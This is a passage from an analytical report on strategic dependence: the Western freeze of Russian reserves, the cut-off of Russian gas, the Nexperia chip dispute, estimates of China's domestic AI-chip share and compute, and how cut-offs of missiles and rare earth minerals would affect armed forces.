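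Days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others froze the Russian reserves held in their jurisdictions. Finance Minister Anton Siluanov said that Russia had lost the use of about $300 billion. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that nobody predicting Western sanctions had imagined such a step. Russia had guarded against one holder acting alone, but its euros were no safer than its dollars once European governments joined the freeze.

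Russia also relied on foreign technology more than its talk of replacing imports suggested. Car production fell by about two thirds in 2022, and the country's largest carmaker, AvtoVAZ, began selling Ladas without airbags or anti-lock brakes.

Western governments, however, overestimated their own control. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year, but it shrank by less than 2 percent. Russia still had its gold and yuan, stopped money from leaving the country and earned a great deal from oil and gas. Companies in China, Turkey and Central Asia supplied many of the goods that Western firms no longer would. Moscow had overestimated its protection, but its preparations helped it keep fighting.

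Russia expected its gas exports to restrain Europe. In 2021 it supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports, or about 150 billion cubic metres. It cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April 2022, reduced deliveries to Germany in June and stopped deliveries through the main pipeline to Germany around the start of September. European gas prices, which had usually been about €20 per megawatt-hour, briefly rose above €300.

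European governments kept supporting Ukraine. They bought liquefied gas from the United States and elsewhere, imported more gas from Norway, and used less overall. A mild winter also helped. By 2023 Russian supplies had fallen to about 43 billion cubic metres, or 15 percent of their gas imports. Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, reported its first annual loss in more than two decades.

Europe did not replace Russian gas completely. Fix and Harris report in *Europe and Great Power Competition* that it imported up to 16.5 million metric tons of Russian liquefied gas in 2024, or some 22 billion cubic metres. They regard this as a sign of how exposed Europe still was. But Russia's leverage had come largely from pipelines, which tie a buyer to one seller. A buyer of liquefied gas can more easily switch to another supplier if it is willing to pay.

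German industry, much like Henry Ashworth, overestimated the damage that losing a key supply would do. In spring 2022 the head of the chemical company BASF warned that giving up Russian gas could destroy the German economy. After the pipeline stopped in September, Germany entered a long stagnation and its chemical industry suffered badly, but the economy did not collapse. Timing explains part of the gap between the warning and the outcome. A cut-off in April would have hurt more, because Germany used the summer to fill its gas stores and prepare terminals for liquefied gas.

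### Nexperia's cheap chips

Nexperia is a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech. It makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that control electric current. Many cost only a few cents, and a car may contain hundreds of them. Few people would have considered them a strategic technology.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power over Nexperia's main decisions. It said it feared the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, which could leave Europe short of chips in an emergency. Four days later China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting.

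Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its chips to China, mainly to a plant in Dongguan that cuts up the wafers, then packages and tests the chips. The Dutch government took control of the headquarters and the more advanced stage of production to protect Europe's supply, but the intervention interrupted that supply because Beijing could still stop most of the finished chips.

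This soon disrupted car production. Honda halted a factory in Mexico in late October and reduced output in the United States and Canada, and European carmakers and parts suppliers warned of stoppages. Other firms make similar chips, but carmakers have to test a new part before using it, which can take months. Carmakers had missed the danger partly because they buy finished components from other companies, which buy the chips. The chips were also easy to ignore because they were cheap, and companies usually watch the suppliers they spend the most on.

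Nexperia's packaging was a weak chokepoint by the definition used here, because rivals could replace it well within a few years. It still mattered because carmakers hold small stocks and could run out in weeks. A substitute that took six months would arrive too late to keep their factories open.

China's control had limits too. The Dongguan plant needed wafers from Europe, and in late October Nexperia's European management stopped sending them. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, Beijing began to exempt some exports from the ban, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. The two halves of the company remained in conflict, and each looked for ways to operate without the other.

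The Dutch government wrongly believed that it could secure the supply by controlling the company. Beijing's beliefs are less clear. It reacted quickly, but there is no public evidence that it saw Nexperia's packaging as a source of leverage before the Dutch acted.

### What the different errors lead to

A holder that overrates its control is likely to make a threat, carry it out and fail. The Confederacy and Russia both chose goods that their customers badly needed, and both caused real hardship, but they wrongly assumed that governments would give up important political aims to end it. Ketagalan Media (2026) draws the same comparison in a commentary on Taiwan and concludes that such leverage weakens once it makes buyers adapt. It expects buyers to take longer to adapt with chips, because making them is much harder than growing cotton.

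A target that overrates its self-sufficiency is likely to ignore a threat it should take seriously, as Russia did with its reserves. Japan, by contrast, knew in 1941 how much American oil it needed but underrated the chance of losing it.

A dependence that nobody has noticed can't deter anyone. China's control over Nexperia's packaging did not stop the Dutch government from intervening, because the government did not expect to lose the chips. The episode may deter the next government that considers taking over a Chinese-owned factory. By then, however, carmakers will have begun to approve other suppliers, so China's leverage may already be shrinking.

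A target can also overestimate its dependence and hold back when it could have acted safely. Jervis calls this self-deterrence. It is the hardest error to find because it leaves no crisis for historians to study.

The four cases can't show how common these mistakes are, because the cases are well known largely for having gone wrong. Jervis observes that scholars study conflict more than peace, and so know little about whether states on good terms see each other accurately. Suppose that 80 out of 100 governments judge their dependence well and 20 judge it badly, and that a crisis follows 5 percent of the good judgements and half of the bad ones. Ten of the 14 resulting crises, or 71 percent, would involve a bad judgement. Anyone who studied only the crises would conclude that governments usually misjudge their dependence.

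Some governments judge their dependence correctly. Franco saw in 1940 that Spain could not manage without Allied oil, and he kept out of the war. A reasonable belief can also precede a bad outcome, because an event with a 10 percent chance sometimes happens. Lavrov had a point about the freezing of Russia's reserves, which few outsiders had predicted.

Jervis advises leaving a large margin for error, because policies that depend on others behaving exactly as expected are likely to fail. A holder following this advice would not rely on a threat that works only if the target's stocks run out in six months, when they might last twelve. A target would prepare for several holders to act together, and would check its dependence on cheap parts as well as expensive ones.

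## How far China can supply its own AI chips

By mid-2026 Chinese companies were probably supplying about 60 percent of the AI chips bought in China. But a domestic chip may provide less computing power than an imported one, and it may contain a processor from Taiwan or memory from South Korea. Nearly all domestic AI chips are also made on foreign machines. China's self-sufficiency therefore varies greatly depending on whether one counts chips bought, computing power, processors made in Chinese factories, or chips made with Chinese memory and machines.

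### Chips bought

The research firm IDC counted about two million AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them (34 percent) and Huawei 572,000 (28 percent), according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent in a year, while Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000. Four other Chinese suppliers, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, together supplied 19 percent. The remaining 19 percent came from smaller Chinese companies and foreign ones such as AMD. If AMD kept the 4 percent it had in 2025, Chinese suppliers' share was about 62 percent.

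Other estimates are higher:

| Estimate | Period | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, count | 2025 | 41 percent |
| IDC, count | First half of 2026 | 47 to 66 percent |
| TrendForce, forecast from June | 2026 | 79 percent |
| TrendForce, forecast from August | Probably 2026 | 90 percent |

The 2025 figure comes from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) is consistent with IDC's later count. According to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026), TrendForce's June forecast covers AI servers and includes 23 percent for chips that Chinese internet companies design themselves.

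The 90 percent forecast is hard to reconcile with IDC's count. Figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* put Chinese companies' shipments at about 1.6 million chips in 2025, and TrendForce expects their high-end shipments to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026. If all their shipments grew that fast, they would reach about 3 million. The 678,000 Nvidia chips from the first half would then make up 18 percent of the market, even if no other foreign chips arrived all year.

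The forecast may leave out chips that reach China unofficially. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its market share there at zero in May. IDC evidently counted chips that Nvidia did not regard as sales to China. These could include old stock and smuggled goods, but IDC did not name the products or say whether they included the advanced B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

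### The compute those chips provide

Suppose Chinese customers buy 100 chips, of which 60 are domestic, and each domestic chip does a third of the work of a foreign one. The 60 domestic chips do as much work as 20 foreign chips, so all 100 chips together do as much as 60 foreign ones. Domestic chips then make up 60 percent of purchases but supply only 33 percent of the compute.

A ratio of one third is realistic for some chips. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5. Nvidia's weaker H20 is only about 0.15 by the same measure, so the domestic share of compute depends on which Nvidia chips IDC counted. The next table compares Huawei with Nvidia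 alone and assumes that the average Huawei chip equals 0.59 H100s.

| If Nvidia's 678,000 chips were all like the | Huawei's share of the two companies' compute |
|---|---|
| H20 | 77 percent |
| H200 | 33 percent |
| B300 | 17 percent |

The real mix is unknown, so nobody can give a reliable figure for the domestic share of compute bought in China.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips worldwide, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute. The Council on Foreign Relations reached about the same figure for 2026 and expected it to fall to 2 percent in 2027. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States. These comparisons use the chips'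 specifications, and the real gap is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature.

Satellite images offer a partial check. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on Huawei's data centre buildings in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much power the equipment inside could use. From that estimate and Huawei's sales, they inferred that the site's chips have as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI sites in China, but has about 7 percent of the compute of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

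### Where the parts come from

Huawei got many of its processors from TSMC. It ordered them through shell companies, according to 3DTested. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) reports that Huawei built up a stock of more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Each of Huawei's 910C chips needs two dies, so the stock was enough for about 1.4 million chips.

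For 2026, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production by working out where it could get memory:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, which Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

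Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for the 950 series. If SMIC makes all the processors for that series and none for the 910C, Chinese factories will supply 71 percent of Huawei's chips. Only 16 percent will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory, though up to 66 percent could contain Chinese memory of some kind.

There is no good public figure for the share of chips made with Chinese machines. For the lithography of advanced chips, the share is probably close to zero, because SMIC prints them on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from ASML, which need foreign parts and servicing.

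Whether a threat works could depend on how the target measures its self-sufficiency. In the earlier invented example, the target attacked if it believed it was more than a third self-sufficient. By that rule, a Chinese leader who went by the share of chips bought would see about 60 percent and attack, but one who went by the share with Chinese HBM would see 16 percent and hold back.

### Why the scarcest part sets output

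A factory cannot finish an AI chip without a processor, memory and packaging, so

output = the smallest of (processors, memory, packaging)

with each part measured by the number of chips it would complete. If China can make processors for a million chips but HBM for only 240,000, it can finish 240,000 chips that use HBM. Doubling its output of processors would add nothing.

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to reduce Huawei's output from 805,000 chips that year to about 300,000 in 2026, unless smuggling or Chinese production filled the gap. Epoch AI later estimated a similar number for chips with Chinese HBM. But Huawei is on course to make five times as many chips in total, mostly because it designed one that does not need HBM.

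This chip, the 950PR, is suited to only one of the two steps in running a model. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, reading through its memory again for each piece. The 950PR does the first step well but the second poorly, because its memory is less than half as fast as the 950DT's. An American official who looked only at the HBM supply would have greatly underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, but the total number of chips would not have shown that half of them were poor at writing answers.

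Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026. After that, AI chip output will depend largely on CXMT, China's biggest HBM maker. Analysts expect CXMT to increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028.

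More memory alone would not close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, because Huawei's chips also do less computing per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, for a total gap in computing power of nearly 200 to one. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 the memory gap will have narrowed to 11 to one, but Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much computing per gigabyte, so the total gap will still be about 100 to one. Even with very rapid growth in Chinese memory production, the chips Huawei makes in 2030 would provide only 12 to 18 percent as much computing power as those Nvidia makes in 2028.

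These projections assume that Huawei keeps to its published plans, but the 950PR shows that it can change them. Even so, working around one shortage would not raise Huawei's output to Nvidia's level, because its processors would still be weaker.

### Printing advanced chips without EUV

SMIC's older machines cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure. Its engineers split each pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another on the same layer, a method called multipatterning. Every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory gets fewer working chips for its money. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit about 20 percent more.

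Defects also limit the size of a die. Suppose a factory leaves an average of 0.3 fatal defects on every square centimetre, scattered at random. The share of dies without a defect is then

yield = e^(−0.3 × area)

Huawei shrank its dies from about 6.65 square centimetres in the 910C to about 4 square centimetres in the 950 series, and Epoch AI thinks it probably did so to improve yield. At one hypothetical defect rate, the change would raise yield from 14 to 30 percent and produce more than twice as much usable silicon from each wafer.

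Smaller dies also provide less computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that, under Huawei's own plans, its next chip for 2026 would be less powerful than its best chip of 2025. Huawei appears to have accepted a weaker chip to rely less on TSMC.

To compensate for weak chips, Huawei plans to pack more dies into each chip and link up to 8,192 chips together. Nvidia normally links 72 in its fastest network. Large groups can make up for weak chips on some tasks, but distant chips communicate slowly, so engineers have to arrange the work to limit how much data travels far. Huawei also intends to stack processors on top of one another, though Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, do not expect this in its AI chips before 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028.

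A Chinese EUV machine would remove the main obstacle to denser chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI does not expect China's efforts to succeed until after 2030.

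ASML shipped its first EUV research prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began using EUV in mass production only in 2019. China may need less time, since it knows the method works and has hired people who understand it. But factories also need many reliable machines, so a first working chip would be little evidence of how many AI chips China could make that year.

### Chips that the counts miss

Smuggled chips may provide a large share of China's compute. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary carried by ChinaTechNews, values the restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. That would buy 250,000 B300s at roughly $40,000 each, which would provide about 70 percent as much compute as Huawei's entire output for 2026. The true percentage for 2026 is probably lower, because smugglers charge more than the normal price and the $10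 billion may cover several years.

Rented compute is even harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates how much of American cloud companies' roughly 16 million H100-equivalents is left after American AI developers rent what they need. It concludes that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 H100-equivalents, about three quarters of Huawei's output for 2026, to 9 million, ten times that output. The cloud companies do not publish the real number or, as far as the post's author knows, share it with the US government.

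Smuggled and rented chips make China look less dependent on the United States than it is, at least in trade statistics. Stockpiles have a similar effect, because Huawei can report rising production while using up foreign parts that it cannot replace. In a cut-off, China could lose rented chips at once, but a ban on memory would reduce Huawei's production only after its stocks ran out.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

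The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading American models by several months or more according to Brookings, and by three to six months according to the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If Huawei makes a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, so short a lag is surprising, but Chinese developers also use foreign chips. Including those chips, Camba estimated that the United States had about five times as much training compute as China.

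Efficiency gains can make up for part of a compute shortfall. The compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute can match the leader's model once the compute needed for it has fallen to a fifth of the original amount. The table shows the resulting lag, assuming both sides know the same methods.

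| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Lag with a fifth of the compute | Lag with a twenty-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 18 months | 35 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 17 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 9 months |

Efficiency gains of tenfold a year or more could explain most of the observed lag without any secret source of compute, but if the gains are only threefold a year, Chinese developers must be getting help from somewhere else.

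Distillation is one possible source of China's progress in AI. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. This costs much less than working out how to produce good answers from scratch. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". It also found that American companies were helping to supply the data that Chinese developers train on. The American developer Anthropic argues that Washington should disrupt distillation and tighten chip controls to preserve the American lead.

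The committee and Anthropic both have reasons to stress copying, since the committee wants action against Chinese AI and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Distillation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because it needs a capable model to train and enough compute to do it. Still, distillation means Chinese developers may depend on American models as well as American chips.

In November 2026 Washington and American AI companies moved against smuggling, rented chips and distillation at almost the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* says Chinese developers had long relied on all three. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models' lag could grow to as much as nine months. If it does, foreign help probably mattered a great deal, but it will be hard to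 tell which kind mattered most because all three became scarcer together. If the lag stays the same, Chinese developers may have become more efficient or found ways around the restrictions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers a middle path between strict enforcement and bargaining more likely than either, which would make the result even harder to interpret.

A chip shortage in China limits the spread of Chinese models less than it limits their training. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American data centres run Chinese open-weight models for their own customers. A Chinese developer can therefore reach users abroad without supplying the compute.

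### How Beijing signals self-sufficiency

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. The phone showed that SMIC could make such chips without EUV lithography, but not how many it could make or at what cost. Many people in both countries nonetheless took it as proof that American export controls had failed.

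DeepSeek's R1 model had a similar effect in January 2025. It performed nearly as well as the best American models and seemed to have cost far less to train, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. But DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia chips. Its parent, the investment fund High-Flyer, had been buying processors for years and was one of five Chinese companies with such a large stock, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek later tried to train another model, R2, on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei engineers, but Epoch AI reports that it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

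Neither company was necessarily speaking for the government, but its role became clearer in 2025. Regulators summoned Nvidia in July over the security of the H20, and on 18 September Huawei published a three-year plan for its AI chips, according to Caixin Global (2025). Huawei also announced that it had its own high-bandwidth memory. That same week, Chinese authorities accused Nvidia of breaking competition law, and the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying its AI chips, according to InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*.

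In 2026, Beijing steered buyers away from the H200, put domestic AI chips on an official procurement list for the first time, and drafted a plan for a national network of AI data centres in which 80 percent of the chips would be Chinese. TrendForce puts the planned investment at about two trillion yuan ($294 billion).

China gave up a lot of compute by declining the H200. The H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the nearly 880,000 chips that Washington had approved by May would have provided roughly as much compute as all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026. A government's claim is usually more believable when the government gives something up to support it, and a country desperate for compute would presumably have taken the chips.

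There are three plausible reasons for that sacrifice. Chinese leaders may have believed that domestic chips were good enough. They may have been bargaining, since negotiators from the two countries were meeting in Madrid in the week of Huawei's announcement, and a buyer who seems not to need a product can ask for better terms. Or they may have wanted to guarantee sales for Huawei and its Chinese rivals, which need revenue to develop better chips and users to find the faults in their software.

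Beijing's confidence in domestic chips does not fully explain why it discouraged Nvidia purchases. Epoch AI reports that Chinese developers still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it, and Beijing began letting in H200s in August. Bargaining with Washington explains the timing in 2025 better than the policy in 2026, when Beijing kept discouraging purchases for months after Washington gave way. Beijing may have been holding out for better chips, but there is little public evidence of that.

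Industrial policy best explains why Beijing is steering ordinary customers away from Nvidia. Under such a policy, Beijing would reserve those customers for domestic suppliers but still let in some foreign chips for the hardest work. Ordinary customers do seem to be shifting to domestic suppliers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, which found that many were considering domestic chips. Beijing's effort to steer them away from Nvidia is therefore good evidence that it wants to become self-sufficient, but much weaker evidence that it thinks it already is.

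The signals could still affect Beijing's own beliefs. Officials who have told companies to buy domestic chips will see the domestic share rise, and may take this as proof that the chips are good enough. Huawei has little reason to tell them how much foreign memory its chips contain.

### How American estimates have shifted

A few weeks after the Mate 60 Pro appeared, Raimondo told Congress there was no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, said Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now puts the figure at about 800,000. Kessler may have been counting only what Chinese factories could make, in which case TSMC's processors and South Korean memory would explain much of the difference.

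By December 2025, officials were giving a much higher estimate. Bloomberg reported that the White House had decided to allow H200 sales partly because it thought Huawei already offered comparable systems and could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs that year, and 1.5 million AI chips in total.

Huawei's production was growing, which justified part of the change in estimates. But Kessler's low figure also helped to defend the controls, and the White House's high figure helped to defend selling chips, since withholding them would achieve little if China could make its own. This resembles Jervis's observation that people who favour a policy come to believe whatever makes it look better.

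Nvidia also had an interest in the higher estimates. Huang said in 2025 that China was right behind the United States. Epoch AI replied in July that Chinese companies still lacked the machines to make enough chips and the software to use them well. Huang has kept his influence in Washington. Nvidia's board dismissed him in November 2026 but reinstated him 11 days later, and ChinaTechNews notes that President Trump had wanted him back.

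The House Homeland Security Committee's November report moves back towards the view that China depends on the United States, this time for AI models. In three years, American officials have underestimated Huawei's output by a factor of about four and then probably overestimated it by a factor of two or more. Those errors concerned a single company, whose products analysts can take apart and whose data centres they can photograph. Washington has much less evidence of how long Chinese leaders think they could manage without foreign chips.

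## What a cut-off would do to armed forces

A cut-off stops armed forces from getting new missiles and chips, but the ones they already have keep working. The damage therefore depends on how fast a war uses those up. Keys (2023), in *Emergency Access to Strategic and Critical Materials*, warns that without raw materials in usable form, arms makers may struggle to replace equipment as fast as forces lose it.

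### Stocks and flows

Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles, builds 50 a month and holds enough magnets for six months of production. If its supplier cuts it off on the day a war begins, the factory stops in month seven, but the existing arsenal remains. The stored magnets amount to 300 more missiles. In a war that outlasts the magnets, the country therefore runs out after

1,300 ÷ missiles fired per month

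| Missiles fired per month | How long they last without a cut-off | How long they last with one |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.9 months | 2.9 months |
| 150 | 10 months | 8.7 months |
| 60 | 100 months | 21.7 months |

The cut-off makes no difference in the fastest war, because the missiles run out before the magnets do. In the slowest war, the country loses more than six years of supply. Some American missile stocks belong in the first row, because Seth Jones of CSIS estimated in *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023) that a war over Taiwan would use up certain long-range missiles in less than a week.

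In practice, subcontractors put the magnets into small motors long before anyone assembles the missile, so finished missiles would keep arriving for some time after the motor makers had run out of magnets. Deliveries would also recover slowly once magnets were available again.

Unlike missiles, AI chips can be used repeatedly. Suppose two rival countries each start with 100 units of compute. One is cut off and stays at 100, while the other doubles its compute every year. After two years the second has four times as much compute as the first, but the first can still do everything it could do at the start. If its methods became three times as efficient each year, the low end of Barnett's range, the same chips would achieve nine times as much after two years.

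Some military tasks, such as finding tanks in satellite images, require only a certain amount of compute, however much the rival has. For others, such as breaking into networks that the rival's own AI defends, having only a quarter of the rival's compute could matter a great deal.

### Minerals in American weapons

Many minerals that China refines go into American weapons, usually in small amounts. Rare earth magnets steer guided munitions and move parts of fighter jets, and rare earths also go into radar, lasers and satellites. Each Virginia-class submarine contains 9,200 pounds (about 4.2 tonnes) of rare earths, according to *Critical Materials*, a 2024 report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

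The claim that each F-35 fighter contains 920 pounds of rare earths is less reliable. Adamas Intelligence's *How much rare earths does an F-35 really contain?* traces it to a single sentence about a 2012 Pentagon study that nobody outside government has seen. *US-China deal, and more DoD money will not loosen China’s grip* estimates only the samarium-cobalt magnets, which withstand high temperatures, at about 50 pounds per aircraft. If Lockheed Martin built 150 of the aircraft a year, they would contain 63 tonnes of rare earths by the first figure and 3.4 tonnes of these magnets by the second.

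For three other minerals, Govini, a company that sells supply chain software to the Pentagon, has counted the weapon parts that need them.

| Mineral | Examples of military use | Weapon parts that need it | American dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimony | Armour-piercing ammunition, night-vision goggles | 6,335 | Imports about 85 percent of what it uses |
| Gallium | Radar and other electronics | 11,351 | Imports nearly all of what it uses |
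| Germanium | Lenses for infrared sensors | 12,777 | China is a dominant producer |

Before China restricted antimony exports, it supplied 63 percent of American antimony imports, according to CSIS's *China's Antimony Export Restrictions*, so it provided roughly half of all the antimony the United States used. The import data come from S&P Global.

Govini found that 87 percent of the supply chains behind these parts use a Chinese supplier at some point. With tungsten and tellurium added, Govini's *From Rock to Rocket* counts more than 80,000 parts that contain the minerals, in 1,900 weapon systems, or nearly 78 percent of the Pentagon's weapon systems. These counts show how widely the minerals are used. They don't measure how many weapons would go unbuilt in a cut-off, because a part with a trace of antimony in its plastic counts as much as a missile's infrared lens. Govini also has a commercial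 interest in high counts, which make its software more attractive.

Some of this dependence is indirect. A speaker in The Cipher Brief points out that antimony is used directly in military products, whereas gallium and germanium mostly affect them through the supply chain. The Pentagon may be late to notice a shortage of an indirectly used material, but it may also be able to buy the finished component from an ally.

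GAO reports that the Pentagon accounts for less than 0.1 percent of world demand for rare earths. That is under 350 tonnes a year if world demand roughly matches the 350,000 tonnes mined in 2023. Adamas Intelligence estimates that American defence magnets use tens to hundreds of tonnes of rare earths a year. A government could therefore protect its arms makers for a long time by giving them priority over carmakers. But mining companies have little reason to build a plant for such a small customer.

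China's export controls of April 2025 were a partial test of a cut-off. Exports of dysprosium and terbium to the United States fell to zero in May and June, according to GIS Reports' *The U.S.-China rare earths gambit*, and defence companies got little relief when civilian shipments resumed. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* describes rapid disruption across allied defence supply chains. The Deep Dive's *US Defense Firms Crippled Under China's Critical Mineral Chokehold* reports less damage than its title suggests. Leonardo, which makes infrared sensors, was down to its "safety stock" of germanium, and a maker of drone parts delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets. These were serious warnings, but neither company had stopped production.

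### Stockpiles in the wrong form

The United States keeps a National Defense Stockpile of materials for wartime. GAO's *National Defense Stockpile* (2024) reports that the number of materials the stockpile was short of rose from 37 to 99 between fiscal years 2019 and 2023. The Pentagon estimated that filling every gap would cost $18.5 billion.

Even the existing stocks may be less useful than they look. The Atlantic Council notes that much of the material is unprocessed ore, which would need extensive refining before arms makers could use it. If the only plants able to refine this ore are in China, it adds almost nothing to the number of months that stocks would last (K in the inequality at the start).

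The United States has begun to buy more minerals for its stockpile. In 2025 the agency that runs it sought to spend $1 billion, including $500 million on cobalt and $245 million on antimony, and Langford reports a plan for a reserve of 3,000 tons of antimony. According to CFR, in February 2026 the administration also announced Project Vault, a separate reserve covering rare earths, antimony and germanium for American companies. The government could presumably direct some of that reserve to arms makers in a war.

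None of these sums reveals how many months a missile factory could run, since that depends mostly on private stocks.

### The Pentagon tries to do without China

From 1 January 2027, American law will bar the Pentagon from buying rare earth magnets, tungsten or tantalum if any stage of production, from the mine onwards, took place in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Earlier rules covered fewer stages. The law amounts to a cut-off that the United States has imposed on its own military, with years of notice.

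The Pentagon has often waived such rules. In July 2026 President Trump restricted the waivers in an executive order, *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* (White House, 2026). A contractor that wants a waiver must name the source of the forbidden material, show that it has made "exhaustive efforts" to find another, and set a timetable for replacing it. The order also requires the Pentagon to make contractors trace every part of important systems back to its raw materials, which suggests that the Pentagon does not yet know how dependent it is.

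On 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, Bloomberg reported in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah that Pentagon officials had told leading contractors to expect waivers in urgent cases. Suppliers had warned that they could not deliver missiles, munitions and engines for the conflict in Iran and elsewhere using only domestic and allied materials. Shares in MP Materials fell as much as 9 percent and shares in USA Rare Earth as much as 10 percent.

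The waivers are some of the best evidence of actual dependence, because the Pentagon is granting them against the president's stated wishes and during a conflict. Contractors have reason to exaggerate their dependence, since Chinese materials are cheaper and finding new suppliers is a nuisance. The White House blames them for neglecting domestic production. But the Pentagon had asked for softer wording on waivers before Trump signed the order, so it evidently took the warnings seriously.

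### When other plants could supply enough

How soon other countries can replace Chinese magnets depends on whether they have to supply their whole economies or only their armed forces. The United States used about 48,000 tonnes of the most common rare earth magnets in 2025 and made 300, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump may need to allow Chinese minerals as U.S. industry struggles* (2026). American companies expected to be able to make 5,000 tonnes a year by the end of 2026. That is about a tenth of what the economy uses but may be several times what the armed forces need. Rare earths make up about 30 percent of such a magnet's weight, so a defence industry that used 300 tonnes of rare earths a year would need around 1,000 tonnes of magnets.

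The new factories may produce less than their capacity, however, and they need metal that has never passed through China. Forecast International's *Critical Materials* (2026) reports that the Pentagon bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials. The company plans to open a second magnet plant in 2028 and reach 10,000 tonnes a year. If it does, ordinary magnets for American weapons could probably come from outside China by about 2028.

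Heavy rare earths will take longer. *Securing rare earth elements a national security imperative, official says* (Vergun, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's testimony that China controls 95 percent of their output. The consultancy McKinsey projects that producers outside China will meet less than 20 percent of world demand for dysprosium and terbium in 2035, according to Fortune (2026). That would be very bad for makers of electric cars but need not be for armed forces, since 1,000 tonnes of magnets with 5 percent dysprosium would require only 50 tonnes of it.

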